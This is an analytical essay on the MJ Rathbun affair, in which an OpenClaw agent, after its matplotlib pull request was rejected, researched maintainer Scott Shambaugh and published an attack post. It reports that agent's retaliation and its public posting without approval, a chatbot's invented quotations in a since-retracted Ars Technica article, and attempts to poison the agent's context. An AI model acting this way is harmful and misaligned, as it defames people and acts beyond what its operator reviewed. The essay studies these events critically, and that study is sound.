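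Most of the press coverage took Shambaugh's side. Willison passed on his account on 12 February, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* told the story largely through his blog. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted Shambaugh's own summary a week later in *Malicious AI* (2026). These reports all relied on Shambaugh's account, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more sceptical. Its reporter saw no way to tell whether the accusations came from an agent acting alone or a person pretending to be one, but did not endorse them.

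### The Ars Technica retraction

Benj Edwards, senior AI reporter at the technology news site Ars Technica, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, published an article on the case there on the afternoon of Friday 13 February. Shambaugh said on the technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me* (2026), that he was enjoying the article until he reached some "pretty nice quotes" attributed to his blog that he had never written.

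A surviving copy of *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* contains three such passages, each two sentences long. In the first, Shambaugh supposedly wrote that maintainers are gatekeepers for widely used software and that attacks by agents put a new kind of pressure on them. In the second, he supposedly warned that agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale, and that even inaccurate material can become "part of a persistent public record". In the third, he supposedly predicted that human intent and machine output would become harder to tell apart, and called for new tools and norms.

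Ars Technica took the article down a couple of hours after Shambaugh commented on it. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to two days after publication, but this is probably the date of the editor's note that replaced the article. 404 Media reported that the site pulled the article on the Friday, and a staff message that a reader copied onto The Shamblog was written that afternoon.

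In his note, published on Sunday 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards", and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that someone had asked ChatGPT for quotations and that it had invented some when it could not open the page. Edwards gave a different explanation the same Sunday, in a statement that Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* reproduces at length. He said he was working in bed with Covid and a fever when he tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations for his outline. The tool refused, he believed because Shambaugh's post described harassment.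 Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words, and put it in his draft without checking it against the blog.

Edwards's account is more plausible, although he had an interest in making the error look innocent. He was there, and the invented passages stay close to the themes of Shambaugh's post, which is easier to explain if ChatGPT had the text. Rei, a Slashdot reader, cited this similarity to argue that "fake" was a misleading word for an accurate summary. Rei has a point about the meaning of the sentences, but readers expect quotation marks to contain a person's exact words. Searching the blog post for each sentence would have shown within a minute or so that all three passages were invented.

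Edwards took full responsibility and said that Orland had played no part in the error. On 27 February, Ars Technica's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the readers' discussion. He said the review was complete and promised a public guide to how the site uses AI. By the next day, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, reported that Ars Technica had fired him. Ars Technica declined to discuss personnel, and Edwards said he could not comment.

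The retraction led some people to think the whole story was false. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had asked Ars Technica to restore the original text and state exactly what was wrong with it, because a vague notice could give more people that impression.

The maintainer first treated the episode as an example of what he feared, because a second AI system had added false information about him to the public record. That is true, but the invented words made him sound thoughtful, so they are no evidence that a chatbot reading the Gatekeeping post would adopt its opinion of him. Three days later he described the retraction as a case of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame, more than 1,300 of them commented on the site's statement, and the people responsible answered under their own names, which nobody had yet done for MJ Rathbun.

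### Outsiders who exploited the episode

Within one or two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, somebody created a cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN. The Shamblog describes the risk of a "pump-and-dump", in which holders talk up a token's price and then sell to latecomers, though Shambaugh thought opportunistic outsiders had most likely created it. DEXrabbit's trading record, *RATHBUN (MJ Rathbun) Token on Solana*, confirms that the token existed but doesn't identify who made it. The stored copy lists no trades in the preceding 24 hours.

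Other people targeted the agent itself. In *Morning Micro-PRs and GitHub Hygiene* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), a post dated 12 February, the agent reported fake requests for API keys (the codes that let a program use a paid service), invented claims about European law, and attempts at impersonation. It closed these entries as spam. A Hacker News commenter looked through one of the agent's repositories and found that most of the entries came from cryptocurrency scammers. The commenter had also told the agent to apologise, and later tried to "poison the context with philosophy", that is, to fill the text the model was working from with distracting material.

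Some of it was closer to heckling. Before maintainers locked the matplotlib thread, one visitor told the agent to become a 22-year-old motorcycle enthusiast from South Korea. According to Slashdot, the agent also blogged about a pull request that would have forced it to either delete its criticism of Shambaugh or lose access to OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many language models. Kim Bruning, one of the readers who had noticed the text planted to make Claude refuse to continue, commented below Shambaugh's third account that the humans were the most frightening part of the affair.

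### Could the post damage Shambaugh later?

Shambaugh worried most about people and programs that would find the post without knowing the background. He said in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) that a day after the attack, the post was on the first page of Google's results for his name. He expected human readers to be confused and hoped they would ask him about it or follow the links to GitHub, but an employer's software might do neither. On The Shamblog, he imagined an HR department asking ChatGPT to review his job application and getting the answer that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

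A chatbot could harm a job applicant just by finding a hostile page and repeating its claims without checking them. It wouldn't need to "sympathize with a fellow AI", as the maintainer suggested ChatGPT might. The employer might never see the page, and an applicant who lost an interview this way would probably never learn why.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots repeat hostile pages. Sherwood News' *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors* describes a test in which a marketing agency asked chatbots 50 questions seeking reasons not to choose a named supplier of business software. Material published by competitors influenced 70% of the answers. An employer's neutral question about a person might bring up less criticism, because the test questions asked for drawbacks and concerned companies. Search Engine Land's *How AI search gives old negative content new life*, an article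 for search marketers, argues that AI summaries can cite an old page long after it has dropped out of ordinary search results.

A later test by NPR, the American public radio network, points the other way. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), reporters asked chatbots questions based on false assumptions, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline. But those stories were in the news, and NPR could check the answers against documents from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. A chatbot that looks up a well-known falsehood can find corrections, but if an agent attacks an unknown person who never replies, the attack may be the only detailed page about the dispute.

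Shambaugh's case now resembles the monastery more than the unknown person, because a search for his name should turn up plenty of articles explaining what happened. Early on, though, his own site blocked AI programs, while the agent's blog was open to anyone. He wrote on 13 February that he had spent some time trying and failing to turn the block off. For at least those first days, a chatbot might have been able to read the full accusation but only other people's reports of his answer.

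Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how chatbots or search engines describe the maintainer. In February he informally asked several chatbots to research the situation, and wrote on The Shamblog that safety filters often ended the conversation at once. He thought the subject was too sensitive for them. Two readers blamed the text planted in the agent's repositories, which is a good explanation for Claude but not for other companies' models. The conversations that ended early don't show what a chatbot would tell an employer.

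### How much harm did it do?

In an interview on 9 March with Jim Weiss, who edits a magazine for actuaries, Shambaugh said that the attack had not bothered him personally and that he was more excited about volunteering for matplotlib than before. Asked whether he had suffered damages, he mentioned no lost work or money (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). He said he did not consider the post libellous because its untrue parts were not seriously damaging, although his posts in February had repeatedly called it defamatory.

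The harm he did suffer was hours of work on a reply, false quotations in a news article, a loss of privacy, and the bad opinion of an unknown number of strangers. He told the Hard Fork hosts that he had never really been a public person and that the episode would now be part of what people found when they looked him up. Some of that publicity came from his decision to reply. In a comment on his second account of the episode, one reader predicted that he had made things worse by responding and would be remembered as the man who argued with a chatbot. Far fewer people would have heard of the Gatekeeping post if he had ignored it, but they would have included people searching for his name, who would have found the accusation without his answer. Replying was probably the better choice for someone who expects to apply for jobs.

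The maintainer's reply appeared the day after the attack, and a few days later he wrote that it had worked, "for now". He called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He knew how OpenClaw agents operated, and he had the time and skill to write a long public answer. He had also removed his personal details from the companies that sell them, which may have limited what the agent could find.

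Shambaugh was also lucky that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that its prose was easy to recognise as machine-written, so he never had to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He told Weiss that he expected such signs to become less reliable. A target who thought a person had written the post might be frightened in a way that Shambaugh was not, even if nobody else believed it.

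The larger harms he described have not happened to him. On The Shamblog he imagined a message threatening to reveal an affair unless the recipient pays $10,000, and one person using a hundred agents to ruin the reputations of thousands. MJ Rathbun asked for no money and published what it had found instead of threatening to. Its post is good evidence that an agent can research a named person and publish a persuasive attack within hours, but much weaker evidence about how often such attacks would make people lose their jobs or force them to pay.

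## Did the agent act on its own?

Only the operator knows what they told MJ Rathbun on the night of 10–11 February, so any answer is an inference. There is strong evidence that software wrote and uploaded the Gatekeeping post. The evidence that nobody asked it to is considerably weaker, and much of it comes from the operator.

In his fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave odds for each. The short names in the table are not his.

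| Hypothesis | What happened | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | The agent wrote and published the post, and the operator did not order, review or approve it | 75% |
| Directed | The operator told the agent to write the post, or saw it coming and approved | 20% |
| Impostor | There was no agent: a person wrote the post, or produced it in an ordinary chat session | 5% |

These odds imply a 95% chance that an agent wrote the post, made up of a 75% chance that it acted unprompted and a 20% chance that someone directed it. They favour the unprompted hypothesis only moderately, by 3.75 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would reach that ratio after three independent clues, each a little over one and a half times as likely if nobody had ordered the attack. Shambaugh listed his evidence but did not show a calculation.

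The 75% also covers more than many people would mean by an agent acting on its own. Shambaugh included two scenarios in it without giving separate odds. Either the operator wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md, such as an instruction not to stand down, which would make the attack a predictable result of negligence, or the agent added them through repeated self-editing.

Some lines contain spelling and grammar mistakes that a language model would be unlikely to make, which suggests that the operator wrote them. Others read like a language model's writing, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator claimed not to know when two of the most combative lines appeared. But the file also included an instruction to notify the user of any change, so if the agent added those lines and followed that instruction, the operator would have been told. Shambaugh's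 best guess was that the operator wrote a few lines and the agent added others.

A week earlier, on 13 February, he had drawn the boundary differently, writing on The Shamblog that if a person had told the agent in its soul document to retaliate, that would count as a human prompting the attack. The published file has no such instruction, but a line about pushing back comes fairly close. People could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the agent acted on its own.

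### What the GitHub activity shows

GitHub records the time of each public action an account takes, such as a comment or an upload. In the same post of 13 February, Shambaugh asked for someone to plot MJ Rathbun's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh used Lehmann's instructions to collect more complete data, which he published on The Shamblog for download. The account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, throughout the 59-hour run. The Gatekeeping post came eight hours into that run.

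An automated system was almost certainly doing the routine work. One person typing everything would have had to stay awake from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Several people could have worked in shifts, but it is hard to see why they would do that to make small changes to scientific software.

The 59 hours of unbroken activity don't show that the agent also wrote the attack. A person could have left it running, written that one post by hand or with a chatbot, and uploaded it through the same account without interrupting the activity. The data fit poorly with Shambaugh's impostor hypothesis, in which there is no agent at all, but they are consistent with a person using the agent's name for a single post.

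The data don't help determine whether the operator gave an order, because the operator's chat messages to the agent don't appear on GitHub. The operator could have typed an instruction to hit back at Shambaugh on the blog in a few seconds, and the agent would then have searched, written and uploaded exactly as it would have unprompted. The 59-hour run is about equally likely with or without an order, so it shouldn't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

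Shambaugh called the activity pattern good evidence that the agent was "acting autonomously at the time", but wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post. Both can be true, because an agent can work for days without step-by-step instructions and still be carrying out an order.

Such an order could also have sounded harmless. Shambaugh had argued that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write something like the Gatekeeping post when a user asks for it on their websites. A reader called ag replied that anyone who wanted the post would have asked for "an emotional response arguing against discrimination", not for a hit piece by name, and that a model might well comply.

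The timing of the attack slightly favours the unprompted hypothesis. The post appeared between roughly 2 and 8 a.m. Shambaugh's time, when an operator in the United States would probably have been asleep. But the operator's location is not public, and Shambaugh chose not to share the clues he found. He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have revealed when a person was at the keyboard. But so many of the agent's actions were replies to other people that he thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

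### Speed, style and the apology

Shambaugh thought the research and the two long posts came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. The published times don't quite establish this. By the agent's account, the whole episode took two hours, and the activity data are consistent with up to eight. A fast writer could list someone's pull requests and type 1,100 words in two hours, and a person with a chatbot could do it in a fraction of that.

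The style of the posts is better evidence. He pointed to the dashes, the bold type, the short questions that introduce a point, and a tone that is equally serious about everything. The operator's statement rambles and has spelling errors. It also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. So a language model very probably wrote the attack, and a person probably wrote the statement. But a model's prose looks much the same whether or not someone asked for it, so we can't tell from the style whether the agent acted unprompted or someone directed it.

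Évelyne, who commented on the fourth post, drew a different conclusion from the tone. Évelyne thought the attack departed too sharply from the agent's other writing and resembled what happens when a person role-playing with a language model steps in to change the genre. On this theory, the operator had come to identify with the character, took its rejection personally and retaliated under its name. That motive is believable, but the blog was only about four days old, so there was little earlier writing to compare, and the agent had not yet written about a maintainer turning it away. A model's tone varies with its subject, so the new subject might explain the change.

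Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* noted that, before the attack, the blog had published an unfilled template titled "Today's Topic", with sentences such as "Today I learned about [topic] and how it applies to [context]". Gizmodo inferred that somebody had directed the agent to produce excitable blog posts. The operator later confirmed telling the agent to blog frequently, reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub.

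Gizmodo was therefore right that the blogging was not spontaneous. This makes the attack less mysterious, because the agent had been told to write about its experiences on GitHub and its pull request had just been rejected. But being told to keep a blog does not mean it was told to attack anyone. The blank template also suggests that nobody was checking the posts before publication, since a reader would presumably have noticed the brackets. On balance, the page slightly favours the unprompted hypothesis.

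The apology is evidence against the theory that an operator was steering the agent for entertainment. Shambaugh noted that the agent made no other attacks, which is not what he would expect of a troll. The apology is much weaker evidence against the theory that an operator gave a single order to attack. Language models readily apologise when people criticise them, so an agent that had attacked on instruction might well have apologised too after angry maintainers filled the thread.

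Shambaugh also argued that the Gatekeeping post stayed online after the apology because no operator was around to remove it. This is hard to reconcile with the operator's account, in which the agent had reported the negative reactions and the operator had replied by the time of the apology or soon after. If so, the operator knew of the dispute and left the post up. This suggests indifference, at least, but doesn't show whether the operator had ordered the post beforehand.

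Giovanni, another reader, searched for the agent's profile picture and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943), an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. Giovanni took this as a hint that a human was behind the account. Kim Bruning replied that it would be stranger for an OpenClaw agent not to have a crab or lobster in its name. Under every hypothesis except the impostor one, a person set the agent up, and that person may have picked the name without having anything to do with the attack.

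### Is the operator's statement credible?

The operator's denial is the only direct testimony about what happened before the post went up. The operator said that the agent ran in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and had its own accounts. By the operator's description, it had been told to find and fix bugs in scientific projects and to schedule most of its own work. The operator also said that their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, and that when it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

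Several details in the operator's statement match earlier evidence. The Two Hours post shows the agent using GitHub's command-line tool, as the operator described. In a muddled comment, the agent also dated its operator's advice to after the matplotlib incident, but the operator could have read that comment, so this match is only weak evidence. None of these details confirms the operator's denial.

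The denial also seems to be missing a "not". As Shambaugh reproduces it, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is literally a confession. An omitted word is much more likely, because the sentence comes between denials of having ordered the attack and of having read the post in advance, and the text has many other errors.

The operator admitted to barely supervising the agent and to telling it not to ask before responding. These admissions are unflattering, but they do little to show that the statement is true, because a dishonest operator might have made them too. Someone inventing an excuse could have claimed to supervise the agent more closely, but an operator who had ordered the attack would still benefit from admitting carelessness instead, since most people judge it less harshly than malice.

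The operator's reply "You respond, dont ask me" also makes it harder to separate the unprompted and directed hypotheses. If the agent got that answer after reporting that Shambaugh had closed its pull request, the operator would have told it to answer him without checking first, but would not have ordered an attack or known that one was coming. Shambaugh's scheme would presumably classify this as unprompted because the operator was minimally involved, though someone else could reasonably call it approval in advance.

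Anonymity does little to show whether the operator was careless or malicious, because either would have had reason to fear the reaction. But it makes the testimony less reliable, because an anonymous author risks almost nothing by lying, while a named one could be exposed by colleagues, friends or records. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* took the author to be the operator, probably correctly, but Shambaugh acknowledged that the post and its copy of SOUL.md "may be completely made up".

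The missing logs count slightly against the operator. A record of the messages from that night would be the best support for the denial, but the operator released the personality file and not the messages. There are innocent reasons for withholding them. The messages might identify the operator, and sceptics could have dismissed them anyway because plain-text files are easy to alter. A log would be convincing only if someone could check it against a copy the operator did not control. The companies that supplied the models may each have held part of such a copy.

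The RATHBUN cryptocurrency token is very weak evidence that the operator directed the attack. The operator would have had a motive to stage the attack if they had created the token, but nobody has connected them with it, and any stranger who saw the story could have made it.

### The six-day delay as a likelihood comparison

The agent's operator came forward in an anonymous statement about six days after the post. Shambaugh listed the delay as evidence that the operator had directed the attack, reasoning that someone horrified by an accident would have spoken up sooner. He listed the fact that the operator came forward at all as evidence that the agent had acted unprompted. Both points concern the same statement, so it is safer to weigh them together.

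The way to do this is to ask how probable the event would be under each hypothesis and divide one figure by the other. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

| When the operator comes forward | If the attack was unprompted | If the operator directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few days | 30% | 10% |
| After about a week | 30% | 20% |
| Never | 40% | 70% |

The operator's silence during the first few days favoured the directed hypothesis by about 1.3 to 1, since silence had a probability of 90% if the operator directed the attack and 70% if it was unprompted. The operator's later statement reversed this. Silence followed by a statement has a probability of 30% if the attack was unprompted and 20% if the operator directed it, which favours the unprompted hypothesis by 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the unprompted one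 a probability of 60% (1.5 ÷ 2.5).

The result depends on the made-up figures. A guilty operator might have come forward to plant an innocent version of events. If the chance of that were 30% instead of 20%, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the statement's timing would not be evidence either way. On any reasonable figures the delay is weak evidence, and it may not even support the conclusion Shambaugh drew from it.

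### The sceptics' case

Daniel Feenberg commented on Schneier's blog, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." He is right that we don't know, because everything above is consistent with someone having prompted the attack in one short message that nobody has published. 404 Media had reached much the same conclusion from the public evidence before the operator's statement appeared.

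Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), a post dated 15 February, draws on its author's earlier review of experiments by AI companies. The review found that signs of autonomy tend to vanish once the researchers disclose their instructions, which often give a model conflicting goals. The post says anyone reporting such a case should establish which model was involved, whether the software opened its own accounts, and whether a person told it to react angrily if someone rejected its code.

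The post treats the matplotlib case as a possible laboratory test, and asks whether Shambaugh took part in the experiment and what his connection to Anthropic was. There is no sign that any laboratory was involved, and the answers to several of the questions, including whether the agent had submitted code to a real project, were already in the GitHub thread and on Shambaugh's blog. The question about angry reactions is still unresolved, because only the operator has responded to it, with a denial.

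Even without the prompt, the available evidence can make some hypotheses more likely than others. The sceptics have a stronger argument when they point out that apparently independent agents had often turned out to have people behind them. The obvious comparison in February 2026 was Moltbook.

### Humans behind the agents on Moltbook

To support the impostor hypothesis, Shambaugh cited an early Tsinghua University study for an estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from "humans masquerading as bots". But the study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), found something rather different.

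Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first fourteen days. Agents on the site were supposed to have scheduled runs, called heartbeats, at least four hours apart. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who kept stepping in would make the intervals uneven. Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

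For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the coefficient is 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a standard deviation of 5.2, which gives a coefficient of 1.30. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and the rest in between.

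The 54.8% is a share of agents. The share of activity would be different, because agents in the autonomous group posted about twice as often. The figure also leaves out the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times. Most importantly, "human-influenced" includes real agents whose owners occasionally tell them to post something, which is much closer to the directed hypothesis than to the impostor one. Shambaugh added that it was unclear which of the two hypotheses the figure reflected.

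The method assumes that agents left alone post on a four-hour timer, but a separate study by Eziz, which Weidener and colleagues summarise, found no reliable four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's posts. If agents left alone don't keep to the timer, irregular gaps are poor evidence of human interference. Regular gaps don't prove independence either. Li traced almost a third of the comments collected in the early period to four accounts that commented on the same posts a median of 12 seconds apart, and took this as the work of scripts under one person's control.

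Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and relied mainly on an unplanned outage to validate it. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had uneven timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if agents with uneven timing had more attentive owners.

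But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in evenly timed agents over the days after the restart to the fact that they didn't need to be reconnected manually. This contradicts the explanation of the first six hours. Also, an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the agent's posts.

Li's findings about the famous posts matter more to the matplotlib case than the overall percentage, because they show that striking behaviour by an agent on Moltbook in those weeks was a reason to suspect a person was behind it. Li looked for the origins of six well-known Moltbook phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a crustacean religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three started with accounts that posted at irregular intervals. Li attributed a fourth, the anti-human manifestos, to people mainly because such posts were only about one-seventh as common after the restart.

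It is uncertain how far this applies to GitHub. People were watching Moltbook for manifestos, so an agent's owner who staged one could expect an audience. Shambaugh argued that there was little reason to expect a blog post about a closed pull request to go viral, and this one became famous largely because he wrote about it. MJ Rathbun's attack is therefore less likely than a Moltbook manifesto to have been staged for an audience, though an operator could still have ordered it out of annoyance.

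The evidence makes the impostor hypothesis very unlikely if it means there was no agent, and Shambaugh's 5% is, if anything, too high. Almost all of the evidence is weak for deciding between the unprompted and directed hypotheses. Shambaugh's odds of 3.75 to 1 in favor of unprompted are defensible, but someone who gives the operator's word no weight could easily arrive at 2 to 1.

### Does the answer matter?

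Shambaugh came to think it mattered little whether the agent had acted on its own. If the operator ordered the attack, anyone can now have software research and defame a stranger with little effort and without being traced. If nobody ordered it, software can do this by accident, and a malicious person could easily cause the same behaviour on purpose. He saw "a distinction with little difference" between a few bad actors with many agents and many badly supervised agents.

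Spiers took a similar view of Moltbook in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*. People had written some of its funniest posts by prompting their agents, but she thought this didn't matter when judging what such agents can do.

The argument works for the question of what agents can do. Whether or not someone ordered the attack, an agent did the research, wrote the post and published it, and the person it attacked had the same trouble finding out who was behind it. The argument works less well for predicting how often this will happen. An attack on command requires somebody who wants to hurt a particular person, but an unprompted attack requires only an agent that meets an obstacle, so unprompted attacks would increase with the number of agents, however well-meaning their owners. The remedies differ too, since a better-designed agent might prevent unprompted attacks, but an operator determined to attack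 someone would choose another agent.

Whether the agent acted on its own also matters for blame, as ag objected in a comment on Shambaugh's second post. Most people would treat an operator who ordered the attack, meaning to harm Shambaugh, very differently from one who carelessly neglected the agent. ag thought it far more likely that a person had wanted to punish Shambaugh, and accused AI enthusiasts of thriving on the confusion between what users do on purpose and what the software does by itself. An operator who did order the attack has a reason to say that the agent acted alone, and is less likely to be questioned about it if everyone agrees that it makes no difference.

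## Why would an agent set up to fix bugs attack a person?

Nothing in MJ Rathbun's published instructions told it to attack anyone, and programmers use all the commands it listed for that night every day. The most likely explanation, based on circumstantial evidence, is that the language model played the combative character described in SOUL.md and wrote what such a character would write after a rejection.

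### From the rejection to the attack

The model chose each command after seeing the result of the last, so an early misreading could affect everything that followed. In the Two Hours post, Rathbun summed up the closing of the pull request as "No technical review. Purely based on contributor identity." This was accurate but incomplete, because it left out Shambaugh's pointer to the discussion in the issue. The model was now working from a summary that described discrimination, and its next steps were consistent with that summary.

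The agent labelled its first lookups "Research the target". Each command in the post has an everyday use:

| What the command did | Why a programmer might run it |
|---|---|
| Fetched a user's public profile | To see who maintains a project |
| Searched one person's issues and pull requests | To find related work before changing code |
| Fetched a pull request's details and comments | To read a review |
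| Recorded a text file and uploaded it to the agent's own site | To publish a blog post |
| Posted a comment on a pull request | To answer a reviewer |

None of the listed commands opens the contributing guide or returns to the issue. After the rejection, the agent researched the person who had applied the rule, but apparently not the rule itself. The list may be incomplete, since it also omits the wider web search that Shambaugh described.

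The agent found Shambaugh's own speed improvements in its search results and recorded this as "Identified the hypocrisy". A post accusing him of hypocrisy was then an easy continuation.

Access controls would not have stopped the attack. GitHub profiles and contribution histories are public, and the agent had a login for its own website. The operator had also told it to answer comments and to blog about its dealings on GitHub. An agent allowed to publish blog posts can publish a cruel one unless somebody checks the text first.

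Curtis, a reader of The Shamblog who was promoting his own agent software, proposed requiring a person's approval for every important action. The attack would then have stayed a draft until the operator approved it. An attentive operator could have stopped it, but this one might have approved the post without reading it.

### How MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md differed from the default

Shambaugh published the agent's SOUL.md in full on The Shamblog. *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (2026), a blog post from the same month, preserves the default file that OpenClaw gave new agents. The main differences are these:

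| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| Conflict | The agent may disagree | "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" |
| Criticism | No instruction | "Call things out." |
| Free speech | No instruction | "Champion Free Speech." |
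| Public actions | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No instruction |
| Limits | Protect private things; send no half-baked replies | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

The instruction "Don't stand down" probably did the most damage. It applies only when the agent is right, but the agent had to judge that for itself and had already decided it was. The next sentence in the file is a warning against letting "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". An agent with that instruction could easily describe a maintainer who rejects its work as a bully. One of the lessons in the Two Hours post, "Don't accept discrimination quietly", is close to a paraphrase.

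In the file, "Call things out" referred only to telling the user about a dumb idea, and it came with the qualification "Charm over cruelty". The agent applied the instruction to a stranger, in public. It described the Gatekeeping post as "calling out the gatekeeping", which may echo the file, though the phrase is common in online disputes.

The "God" line could have led the agent to blame the reviewer for the rejection, because a model playing a brilliant programmer would be unlikely to blame the code. Theahura, whose newsletter article Shambaugh quotes, suspected this line and the one about free speech, but called the whole configuration "very tame". Shambaugh was also struck by how ordinary it was. He saw no sign of jailbreaks, the elaborate prompts people often use to get around a model's training and make it misbehave.

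The file contained a rule that should have prevented the attack, "Don't be an asshole", which plainly covers inventing a stranger's insecurities and publishing them. But the rule is vague, and people who write angry posts about injustice rarely think it applies to them. AI companies also train their models to object to discrimination, so a model that has misread a rejection as discrimination may treat the attack as the decent thing to do. Another rule, "Don't leak private shit", didn't help much because the contribution history was public.

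The default cautions missing from MJ Rathbun's file may matter as much as the lines added to it. Besides the instruction to ask when in doubt, the default told agents to "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)". MJ Rathbun's file had nothing equivalent. The default wording might have made the agent pause, but its operator habitually told it not to ask.

Before the operator's statement, Shambaugh had argued on The Shamblog that the default file could have been enough to cause the attack. If an operator had added only that the agent was a specialist in scientific code, he suggested, it might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity, and an indignant post would be a "resourceful, opinionated" reply. This is possible, but he had not tested it, and the real file was much more combative than the one he imagined.

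A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* still had the original cautions about public actions, but by November OpenClaw had replaced them with an instruction to "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." The new wording is more specific, but it might not have stopped MJ Rathbun, whose operator had asked for frequent posts about its work on GitHub.

The agent didn't follow its personality file consistently. One line reads "Brevity is mandatory", yet the Gatekeeping post was about 1,100 words long. The Decoder went too far when it said in a subheading that the file "drove" the aggression. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious test of rerunning the agent without the suspect lines.

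### Can a personality file change an agent's conduct?

The closest experiment shows that SOUL.md can change an agent's style. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. They varied SOUL.md in some agents, the language model in others, and the operating rules in AGENTS.md in the rest. One measure was the number of contradicting phrases, such as "I disagree" or "however", per hundred sentences.

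On this measure, the personality file, SOUL.md, had the largest effect, though the choice of model mattered too. An agent scored 10.8 with the default SOUL.md and 32.7 with one written to make it a contrarian. Changing the model while keeping the default SOUL.md gave scores from 13.6 to 20.2, and changing AGENTS.md gave scores from 4.8 to 7.0.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of SOUL.md. Each session started with a message telling the agent to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", a reminder that MJ Rathbun may not have had. The experiment also used only one agent for each setting, and its count of argumentative wording included every "but". More importantly, Wilson and colleagues didn't measure attacks on people, and an agent can contradict everyone on a discussion site without searching for material about any of them.

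SOUL.md is only one of the files an agent receives. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes AGENTS.md as the primary file governing how an OpenClaw agent behaves. Something in MJ Rathbun's AGENTS.md or memory could have contributed to the attack.

### Who wrote the combative lines?

Much of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md appears to come from a stock text. OpenClaw's documentation includes the "Molty prompt", a set of eight instructions that users can paste into a chat to make the agent rewrite its SOUL.md. Six of them reappear in MJ Rathbun's file with little change, including those on strong opinions, brevity, humour and swearing. Both texts give the same two examples of when to swear.

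A change of pronouns suggests that an agent did the rewriting. The Molty prompt includes the line "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." In MJ Rathbun's file this became "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." "I" refers to the user in the prompt and to the agent in the file. A model carrying out the instruction would naturally make that switch, but a person copying the text would have had little reason to.

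The prompt could also explain the missing cautions. It tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate, adding, "If it could appear in an employee handbook, it doesn't belong here." A rule about asking before acting in public could easily be deleted on those grounds. OpenClaw's guide lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, though it also says that an agent's tone must suit public replies.

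This origin is uncertain for two reasons. It is unclear when OpenClaw published the prompt, and MJ Rathbun's file lacks a sentence that the prompt tells the agent to add word for word. The operator may have used an earlier version, copied another user's file, or edited the result. The lines certainly circulated, since *Is this machine playing?*, a paper from October 2026, gave its research agent a file with much of the same wording, plus an order not to modify it.

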